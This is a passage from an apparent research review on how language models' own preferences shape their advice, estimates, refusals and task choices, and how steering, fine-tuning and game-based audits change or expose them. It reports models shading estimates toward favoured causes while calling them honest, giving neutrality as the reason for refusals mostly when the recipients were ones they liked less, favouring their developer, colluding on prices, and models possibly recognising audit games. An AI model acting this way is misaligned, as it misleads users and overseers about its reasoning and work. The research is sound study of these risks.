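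In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a model can probably tell that no sponsor exists. Ackerman answered that the harmful causes appeared in the same prompts and did change behaviour, and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' reasoning. The change in behaviour shows that the models read the sentence, but not that they believed it. A model could react badly to the word "bioweapons" in a story it knows to be fictional. Another reader asked how people would behave in the same contest. Zhou and Ackerman have no human data, and paid writers might not write better for a cause they like either.

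The null result also depends on the type of task. Ackerman first tried a strong plea for effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, and scores didn't improve, so a preferred outcome could hardly have raised them either. The researchers also left out the most capable models because of cost. They let models reason before writing only in the essay task, where reasoning didn't change the result.

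### Small effects on tests, and one exception

A study from the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of task. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) first had five unnamed models from two developers rank 72 possible recipients of donations. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models thousands of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a particular recipient if the answers were correct.

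Two of the five models answered more accurately for recipients they preferred, one tended to do the opposite, and two showed no significant relationship. Even in the model with the clearest pattern, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

The researchers also tried longer tasks that required searching the web, running code or solving hacking puzzles. They compared each model's performance for its five favourite recipients and its five least favourite, and found no significant difference. But they acknowledge having too few runs to detect a small effect, so they would have missed a gap like the one on the reading questions.

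Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training a model to be helpful may suppress its preferences when it works for a user, and they could then reappear where that training is weaker. Or the rankings may be shallow associations from the training text, strong enough to order a list but not to affect the model's work. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but the first would give users more reason to worry.

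*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports one contrary result, from an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Completing the transfer directly produces the outcome, whereas a better essay in the writing contest only improves the odds of winning against unknown rivals. Until someone replicates the result on other tasks, it is a reason to doubt that preferences never affect effort, but not evidence that they usually do.

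### Advice and refusals

Slama and colleagues found far stronger effects when they left the choice to the model. They showed each model pairs of recipients and asked which one the user should give to. Each model's recommendations closely matched its stated preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When they asked the models how to distribute $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

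Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question when the options are charities. A model that judged one charity more effective could sensibly give the same answer to both. The prompt also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own ranking. The result still supports the claim that tendencies determine what models choose when the choice is open, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad for the user.

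The refusals are more revealing. To get usable answers, the researchers had started the models' replies with words of agreement. Without those words, the models often declined to choose, and the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they favored less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

Three of the models also cited a need to stay neutral in 27% to 30% of their refusals for the quarter of recipients they liked least, but in only 1% to 2% for the quarter they liked most. Nearly all the other refusals for the most-liked quarter described the decision as a personal one. Neutrality was therefore partly a way of turning down requests about recipients the models liked less. A user who saw only one refusal would have no reason to suspect this pattern.

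### Letting the model pick its own task

A model asked which of two charities it prefers does not have to act on its answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to give the choice consequences by having 20 models pick one of two tasks and then do it. In their first experiment, both options were the same task, but one was twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. The models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output.

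This aversion was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58 and not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues find the aversion surprising because developers want models that will do tedious work. But the models might be avoiding errors rather than tedium, because a long list of temperatures offers many chances to make a checkable mistake and a long list of metaphors offers hardly any.

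In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers wrote the rest by letting models generate text freely, then writing questions that would elicit similar text. Almost every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all other categories, and requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments were among the least popular. Typically, a model would choose its favourite category over its least favourite 97% of the time. The preference for leisure questions may partly reflect their style, since the models also favoured well-written questions and the leisure questions were probably more polished than those from Quora.

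Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. They call this covert sycophancy, but that term may be too strong, because passing over a question when another is available differs from answering a direct question dishonestly.

The third experiment used 180 realistic work assignments from nine industries. Models tended to choose professional, scientific and technical work over real estate, retail and finance. They agreed with one another less than they had about the Quora questions, with typical rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 compared with 0.79. A company's choice of model would therefore matter more if its agent selected jobs from a queue than if it selected questions.

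All three experiments support the claim that a model's tendencies decide the choices left to it. They don't measure how well a model performs the tasks it tends to choose. Wang and colleagues argue that the choices are genuine because the model has to do the work. That assumes sorting 160 words is a burden to a model, which is part of the dispute. In most everyday use, the user assigns a single task, so the model has nothing to choose between.

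### When the model's values change the answer

Betley and colleagues tested whether models' values affect their answers even when a user asks for a factual estimate and doesn't mean to leave the model any choice. In one test they asked for rough estimates of quantities that nobody knows, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They asked the plain question many times and took the model's median answer as a threshold. They then added a note saying that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above the threshold and to a bad cause if it wasn't. In another version they swapped the causes. Both versions still asked for the most accurate estimate.

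A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side about half the time. The researchers define bias as

bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

so 0 means no effect and 1 means that every answer triggers the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that about 90% of their answers landed on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. All of them had received the same instructions.

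In one Claude Opus 4.6 run, for example, an estimate below 40 million would lead to the good donation. The summary of the model's reasoning starts at 54 million spots and drops to 52.6, 48 and 41 million before a final answer of 36 million. It repeatedly describes the estimate as honest and unaffected by the bet. Qwen models were also biased, but their reasoning often included open statements that they were aiming for the good cause.

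Some of this could be an attempt to please the user, who presumably wants the good cause to win. Betley and colleagues tested this by making the estimate decide only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still leaned towards the user, but less than before, so siding with the user seems to explain only part of the effect.

In one of their more realistic tests, a user says she is considering investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google, its developer. A model might reasonably treat the question as one about that particular company, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic when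 the user asked about the whole industry and the company appeared only as a tag at the end of a tweet.

In another test, which resembled office work, coding agents graded answers in a spreadsheet that attributed them to different models, although one model had written them all. The agents gave higher grades to answers attributed to more capable models. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, also graded answers attributed to an older Claude model above those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two sets of answers.

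The tests don't rank models fairly. Betley and colleagues developed most of them on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse by comparison. A low score may also mean that a model has weaker preferences about the outcome, not that it is better at setting them aside.

These results seem to conflict with the writing contest, since both experiments attach a good or bad outcome to a piece of work. The likely explanation is that the bet gave the model more room to change its answer. It only had to choose a different number from a wide range of defensible ones, whereas winning the contest required it to write better than it otherwise would, and its training already rewards good writing. A tendency can therefore affect the content of an answer without making the model work harder. We expect the largest effects where nobody can easily check the answer, as with forecasts and valuations.

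### From stated preferences to decisions for a client

Buchanan and Foster found that models also differ in the portfolios they choose. A client may not be able to predict how a model will act for her by asking it a few questions about fairness and money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such predictions in games where models' choices affect their own payoff, a partner's payoff and the environment. It fitted preferences to each model's answers to direct questions and used them to predict the final round of the games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with. The size of the errors on the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

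This weakens the claim that a measured tendency determines a model's choices in general. It may determine only choices that resemble the ones used to measure it, as donation advice resembles a ranking of charities. None of these experiments had a model spend a client's money or bargain for a client, and a questionnaire ranking would poorly predict how it would do either.

### Advice about everyday dilemmas

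Many people ask models for advice about jobs and relationships, where there is often no correct answer. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, collected 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, more than half of them from a forum for women. In one dilemma, the writer is deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. The researchers used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability, and grouped the 2,288 values into four broad categories: growth, security, achievement and connection. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose an option in every dilemma.

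Each value's score is the average rate at which a model chose it over each of the other values. If a model chose growth over security in 60% of the dilemmas that involved both, over achievement in 50% and over connection in 70%, growth would score 60%. In all three models, connection scored significantly lower than every other value, and growth scored higher than security. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the order explains little of these differences.

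These results support the claim that tendencies decide open choices, but they don't show that the advice is skewed. The researchers didn't compare the models' choices with people's choices, and the options may not have been equally good. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship often has a reason to end it. If staying counts as choosing connection, a sensible adviser would often recommend leaving without valuing connection any less. GPT-4o also labelled the options it was later tested on, although two of the researchers checked 800 of its labels and accepted 92% of them.

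Here the three models mostly leaned the same way, unlike in the tests about AI companies. A person who checked with a second model would often get the same result and might mistake it for independent confirmation.

Advice also has to persuade someone before it changes an outcome. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared how much people gave to charity after chatting with a model, after chatting with another person, and without any advice. Donations averaged £25.80 after the model's advice, £28.30 after a person's and £30.40 without advice, but none of the differences were statistically significant. The data favour the model's advice having no effect by odds of only about 2.4 to 1, so a small effect remains possible.

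The models in that experiment were more likely than the human advisers to mention their own donation preferences. But the amount people chose before the conversation strongly predicted what they finally gave. The donors could hear the model's view and keep their own. When a coding agent grades a spreadsheet and another program acts on the grades, nobody has the chance to consider the model's view and reject it.

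## Whether an adjustable tendency is compatible with neutrality

Defenders of the tool view can argue that a model's default tendencies are like a word processor's margins, which users are free to change. The strength of this argument depends partly on how well people can change a model's tendencies in practice. They can describe a character for it to play, tell it how to choose, alter its internal activity while it runs, or train it further.

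### Giving the model a character

A persona prompt is an instruction to a model to answer as a described person. Cook and colleagues tried 60 personas on the dictator game, in which the model divides a pot with the user. The personas came from Nemotron-Personas, which NVIDIA released in June 2025, a set of fictional Americans whose ages, jobs, schooling and home towns follow national statistics. One of them, Kayla, is a 54-year-old married secretary with a warm manner and an "occasional competitive streak." They varied the wording of the instruction, put the description in either the system prompt or the user's message, and collected about 25,000 offers from each of seven models.

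If personas worked well, knowing which character a model was playing would help predict its offer. The table shows how much of the variation in each model's answers the economists could explain this way in the dictator game and the job search.

| Model | Dictator game | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 64.8% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Phi 4 | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
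| Mistral v0.3 | 2.5% | – |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | – | 6.2% |

Only Gemma 3's offers depended much on the character. It offered nothing without a persona and usually offered something with one, though it was more likely to keep the money when the character had studied business, education or a technical subject. Some of the 64.8% comes from where the description appeared rather than from the character. Moving the description between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma's average offer by 0.185, nearly a fifth of the pot.

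The low figures don't prove that the other models ignored the instruction. Kayla's description doesn't specify how she would divide $510, so a model could play her faithfully and still make the same offer as it would for an accountant. In one reply, Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant called Kathleen and offered 45%, explaining that "as an experienced accountant, I value fairness and balance." The persona changed the model's stated reasons more than its offer. The test therefore shows that describing a person is a poor way to set a model's fairness, but it doesn't show that models can't follow instructions about fairness.

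*Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma's 2024 study of dictator games, also found that the effect of a persona varied with the model and the wording, and followed no clear pattern. In the job search, personas explained almost none of the variation, even for Gemma 3, although Cook and colleagues had expected the descriptions to convey different levels of patience and risk tolerance.

### Telling the model how to choose

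Users can also state an aim instead of assigning a character. This works well when the aim settles the trade-off and the task is simple. In the *Homo silicus* experiments, models chose between two fixed allocations, and those told to care only about their own payoff mostly chose accordingly.

It works less well when the best move depends on another player. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe an experiment they published with Amit Dhanda in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o played 50 sessions of ultimatum games, prisoner's dilemmas and trust games, where one player hands over money and the other decides how much to give back. The researchers varied the payoffs and also asked the model what it expected the other player to do.

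GPT-4o was generous, with an estimated guilt of 0.67 against 0.24 for people in the same games, but its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Its average behaviour shifted modestly when it was told to be purely self-interested, or to follow Kant and choose what would be best if everyone in its position did the same. But it did not become the kind of player described, because its choices still barely responded to the payoffs and still had little to do with what it expected from the other player.

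A user who doesn't want to spell out an aim might ask the model to be rational. In experiments by Bini and colleagues, adding a sentence that asked for this raised the share of rational answers by only three or four percentage points. Even full compliance would leave most trade-offs open, because rationality in the economists' sense requires only that choices be consistent. Two consistent models could still pick different portfolios because one is more averse to risk.

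The word "rational" may also imply a preference for self-interest over fairness. Cook and colleagues used "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent" as opposite instructions, and by the rational choice they meant keeping the money. If models have learned the same association, a user who asks for a rational way to divide an inheritance could get a selfish one.

### Adding a direction to the computation

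Cook and colleagues used that pair of instructions to build control vectors from a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it updates layer by layer as it processes a prompt. They wrote two prompts that differ only in a few words, one describing a rational agent and one a fair agent. They ran both through the model and subtracted one set of activity from the other. Because only those few words differ, the result should correspond to the contrast between self-interest and fairness.

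In symbols, let v(x) be the model's activity on the rational prompt and v(y) its activity on the fair one. The control vector is

Δ = v(x) − v(y)

While the model answers a new question, the economists add sΔ to its activity at each step, where s is a strength they choose. A positive s pushes the model towards self-interest and a negative s towards fairness.

A real layer has thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activity is (0.9, 0.2) on the rational prompt and (0.5, 0.6) on the fair one, so Δ is (0.4, −0.4). A new question produces (0.6, 0.5). Adding sΔ with s = 0.5 gives (0.8, 0.3), which is closer to the rational prompt, and s = −0.5 gives (0.4, 0.7), which is closer to the fair one. The later layers then continue from the altered numbers.

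The economists built their vectors from many such pairs, all based on the version of the dictator game disguised as a currency trade. The vectors made little difference in that version, probably because the disguise already pushed most offers towards zero. They moved offers considerably in the plain game, which the economists had not used to build them. Offers fell towards zero at high strengths and rose towards half at negative ones. Even Gemma 3 became generous, though only at extreme settings. The effect on the plain game suggests that the vectors captured something more general than the wording of a currency trade.

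Steering worked less well in the job search. The economists built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, since a worker who might die tomorrow takes a risk by waiting. Neither vector worked clearly better. The risk vector moved Phi 4 across a wide range of implied patience, up to a discount factor of about 0.85, but Gemma 3 didn't respond to it at any strength. Raising "risk tolerance" in Phi 4 would therefore also change how long it held out for a better wage, which the user might not intend. Cook and colleagues suspect that some preferences are spread too widely through a model for one direction to capture them.

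Changing a tendency this way also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a closed model don't have. A company that runs an open model could add a vector without its customers seeing any trace of it in the conversation.

### Training it further

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so the new behaviour doesn't depend on a prompt. Buchanan and Foster used it to give Llama 3.1 (8B) a chosen risk aversion, β\*. For each pair of portfolios in the training set, they calculated how large the gap between the logits for A and B would be if the model had that risk aversion:

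Δz\* = κ(Δμ − β\*ΔR)

Here Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in average squared return, and κ sets how firmly the model should choose. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between this target and the model's actual gap across all the pairs.

The table compares the original model with the two trained copies. The last column is a worked example using the published estimates. It gives the chance that each version picks a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation over one with a 12% return and a 45% standard deviation, ignoring the order in which the options appear.

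| Version | Estimated β | Identical options | Inferior option | Transitivity | Picks the safer portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0091 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 | 61% |
| Target 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.994 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Target 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.987 | 0.800 | 0.958 | 84% |

The first estimate is 13% below its target and the second about 1% above. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors put both just outside. These differences are too small to matter to an investor. Training also nearly removed the habit of favouring one label when the two portfolios were identical, but the more cautious copy became somewhat less transitive and more easily swayed by an inferior third option.

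Both targets are below the original model's β, so the experiment made a cautious model bolder but never more cautious. In the example, the 0.0045 copy picks the safer portfolio more often than the original only because it chooses more firmly. The copies were tested on new portfolios, but with the same kind of question as in training. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether a measured preference persists through long reasoning or carries over to a different kind of decision.

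Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning also succeeded with GPT-4o where instructions had not. They wrote a few hundred examples, each pairing a set of payoffs with the move that a particular formula recommends and reasoning for it. One group of examples used the formula for a purely self-interested player, and the other used the formula for a player who also gives weight to Kant's principle. After training, the model's estimated preferences moved substantially towards the chosen formula, and its moves began to fit its expectations about the other player.

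The training also changed the model's behavior outside the games. The Kantian version resisted 84% of attempts to get it to break its safety rules, up from 22%, and did better on a test of social bias, although it made up facts as often as before. In a simulated market, two copies of the model repeatedly set prices after reading a prompt that told them not to undermine profits. The original GPT-4o drifted up to the monopoly price and sometimes above it, the self-interested version settled at the monopoly price, and the Kantian version resisted stable collusion.

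These side effects were mostly welcome, but nobody trained for them. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave worse on unrelated matters. A bank that fine-tunes a model to be less cautious with portfolios would therefore need to test for side effects as well as for the change it wanted.

### The same instruction in different tasks

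*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* tested whether an instructed preference stays constant, as a two-centimetre margin does from page to page. The researchers wrote personas in ordinary language that told a model how much to care about money, equality and the environment, and whose money mattered. Each persona was based on a set of target weights adding up to 1. Gemma 4 (31B), Qwen 3.8 (27B) and Meta's Muse Glimmer (30B) then played as these personas in three games of up to five rounds. In the public goods game, players contribute to a common pot. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of their money if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much.

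Each game also had a separate environmental result, which the prompt described in numbers. The models answered 15 sets of direct questions as well, such as how to divide money between themselves and an environmental cause. The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices, allowing for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random slips so that mistakes wouldn't be counted as preferences.

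The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations from 0.83 for the direct questions to 0.92 for the collective-risk game. A persona told to care only about itself looked selfish, and one told to care only about the other player looked generous. But the estimates for the persona meant to care only about the environment were quite different across settings.

| Setting | Estimated weight on the environment (target 1) |
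|---|---|
| Collective-risk game | 0.985 |
| Direct questions | 0.945 |
| Public goods game | 0.879 |
| Common-pool game | 0.423 |

The common-pool figure may not mean that the models failed to follow their instructions. In that game, taking less protects the stock and can also raise a player's own earnings, so the same moves can reflect a high weight on either nature or money. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may not distinguish well between different weights. But the estimated weights predicted new choices better than the instructed ones in all three games, which suggests that at least some of the departures from instructions were real.

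Smaller differences between instructions had less clear effects. Personas meant to put a third of the weight on money and personas meant to put half on it had nearly the same average estimated weight in the games, 0.471 and 0.484. Direct questions would also mislead someone checking whether an instruction had worked. Personas told to care only about money put an average weight of 0.984 on it in the games but 0.626 in the direct questions.

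The researchers tried only one wording per persona, and their scripted partners followed rules stated in the prompt. In real negotiations, a model's behaviour would probably have more room to differ from its instructions.

### What a setting asks of its user

Defenders of the tool view have a good case when a user knows that a model leans towards even splits, wants something else and says so, because the model will often do what she asks. But few users are in that position. Many don't know that the model has a tendency they can adjust, and even a saver who knows about its risk aversion would struggle to say what she wants instead. Buchanan and Foster needed a target for β before they could train for it, and hardly anyone knows their own β. If she tells the model that she is "fairly cautious," it still has to decide how much return a fairly cautious person gives up for safety.

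She would also find it hard to check the result, because she could infer little about the model's attitude to risk from a single recommended portfolio. One check may not be enough either, as the environmental personas show. A model that passed her test with direct questions could still weigh things differently when it negotiates for her.

Some decisions will always fall outside the instruction. A traveller who asks an agent to book a cheap flight with a short journey hasn't said whether an extra stop is worth saving $60, or whether she would accept a ticket she can't cancel. If she added both points, the agent would soon meet another choice she hadn't thought of. Buchanan and Foster argue that nobody who delegates can state their preferences in advance for every decision that might come up. Longer instructions leave fewer decisions to the agent's defaults, but they can't cover them all.

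The tool view also assumes that the setting stays fixed until the user changes it. Gemma 3's offers changed by almost a fifth of the pot when the same description moved to another part of the prompt. Suppose a company gives its shopping assistant a friendly character with a business degree, only to set the tone. If the assistant runs on a model like Gemma 3, the degree might also make it keep more of the money in a negotiation. Trhlik and colleagues found that simply saying the text was for Reddit or a school essay also shifted what models valued. Because models respond to prompts in these ways, a user or anyone else who writes part of the prompt can adjust a model by accident as well as on purpose.

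This evidence shows that people can rarely remove the added weighting altogether. They replace it with another, and only for the choices that their instruction covers. The evidence does not show that a model has aims, and an easily adjusted tendency is, if anything, some evidence against them, since we would expect an agent with firm aims to resist being given new ones.

### Human advisers and ordinary software have defaults too

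A defender of the tool view can answer that if an unrequested default makes a language model non-neutral, then no adviser or program has ever been neutral, and the objection isn't specific to language models. A financial adviser whose client says nothing about risk will still recommend something, and her own temperament will influence the recommendation. The bill-splitting spreadsheet has a default too.

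This is a good answer to anyone who treats defaults as a defect peculiar to AI, or as a sign that a model wants something, but it doesn't make the defaults harmless. People generally think advisers add something of their own, and they expect an adviser to ask about a client's attitude to risk before recommending anything. An adviser who skipped the questions and invested according to her own temperament would be at fault, even if she would have followed any instructions she was given. A model could also ask first, at least when it is talking to a person.

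Models' defaults are also less predictable than those of ordinary software. The bill-splitting template gives the same answer whether the diners call it a dinner or a business lunch, and anyone can open the cell and read the formula. Llama 3.1 (8B) lost almost all of its risk aversion when Buchanan and Foster laid out the same figures more compactly. A user can't correct for a default that changes with the layout of the question the way she could for a fixed one.

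The number of people affected also matters. Advisers differ, so their quirks partly cancel out, whereas everyone who relies on one model gets the same leaning. Buchanan and Foster warn that when many people delegate their choices in the same market, a model's attitude to risk affects how the whole market allocates resources, not just the individuals using it. Popular software can have this effect too, so models differ from it in degree.

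### Auditing models with economic games

If defaults are unavoidable, users could at least learn what they are. Cook and colleagues suggest preference audits, in which an evaluator gives a model familiar economic problems, estimates the goals its choices imply, and repeats the test over time to see whether those goals shift.

Chen and colleagues have a more detailed plan, which starts from what a regulator worries about and picks a game to match. Some of their pairings are:

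| Concern | Game | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Two sellers repeatedly set prices | Whether prices drift towards competitive, monopoly or collusive levels |
| Honesty with other people's money | Trust game | Whether the model gives money back as the temptation to keep it changes |
| Fair division | Ultimatum or dictator game | How offers respond to the model's role, to inequality and to the risk of refusal |
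| Public administration | Allocation and queueing games | Whether the model applies the same rules to different people |

The evaluator would need only controlled access to the model, not its weights or training data, and would compare the model's estimated preferences with those of people who have played the same games. Chen and colleagues liken this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. A certificate would cover a particular version of the model with its system prompt, tools and area of use, and would lapse when any of these changed. To encourage developers to take part, the law could presume that if a certified model later caused harm, its developer had not been negligent, unless someone showed otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand the tests.

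A developer could cheat by training a model to recognise the famous games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues would hold back new payoffs and stories for the test, and would treat deliberate recognition as the law treats software that detects an emissions test. They also point out that splitting evenly whatever the payoffs reveals such training. But a model can recognise a game even if its developer hasn't cheated, as Phi 4 seemed to do in the Federal Reserve tests. An auditor who found fair play would still have to determine whether it would continue in ordinary use.

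There is some evidence that a model's choices in games can predict its behaviour elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences* estimated a model's preferences and habits from one game and used them, unchanged, to predict its choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that knew the persona's instructions and assumed perfect play. Preferences estimated from the direct questions matched the games less well, especially on money and the environment. An audit should therefore probably rely more on games than on questionnaires, although this comparison covers only three mid-sized open models and three games with the same kinds of outcome.

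Chen and colleagues caution that a few numbers can summarise any set of choices, so a profile is useful only if it predicts choices outside the games that produced it. This matters because, in the Federal Reserve estimates, quite different values of inequality aversion fit the same offers equally well. A useful audit would report the model's default, how far it moves when the evaluator reorders the options, rewords the question or changes the task, and how closely the model follows a stated preference. For Ministral 3, the audit would report that estimated risk aversion fell by more than half under two other prompts, and that the model favoured whichever portfolio came first. A bank could then fix the wording, ask each question in both orders, and have its customers state their attitude to risk.

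A federal agency would learn much more about how a model handles money from an audit of this kind than from the paperwork that OMB has it collect from sellers. Someone would still have to decide which default to prefer, for example whether a guilt of 0.67 is too high for a model that bargains on a customer's behalf, or about right for one that allocates benefits. Chen and colleagues would have public bodies set different standards for different uses.
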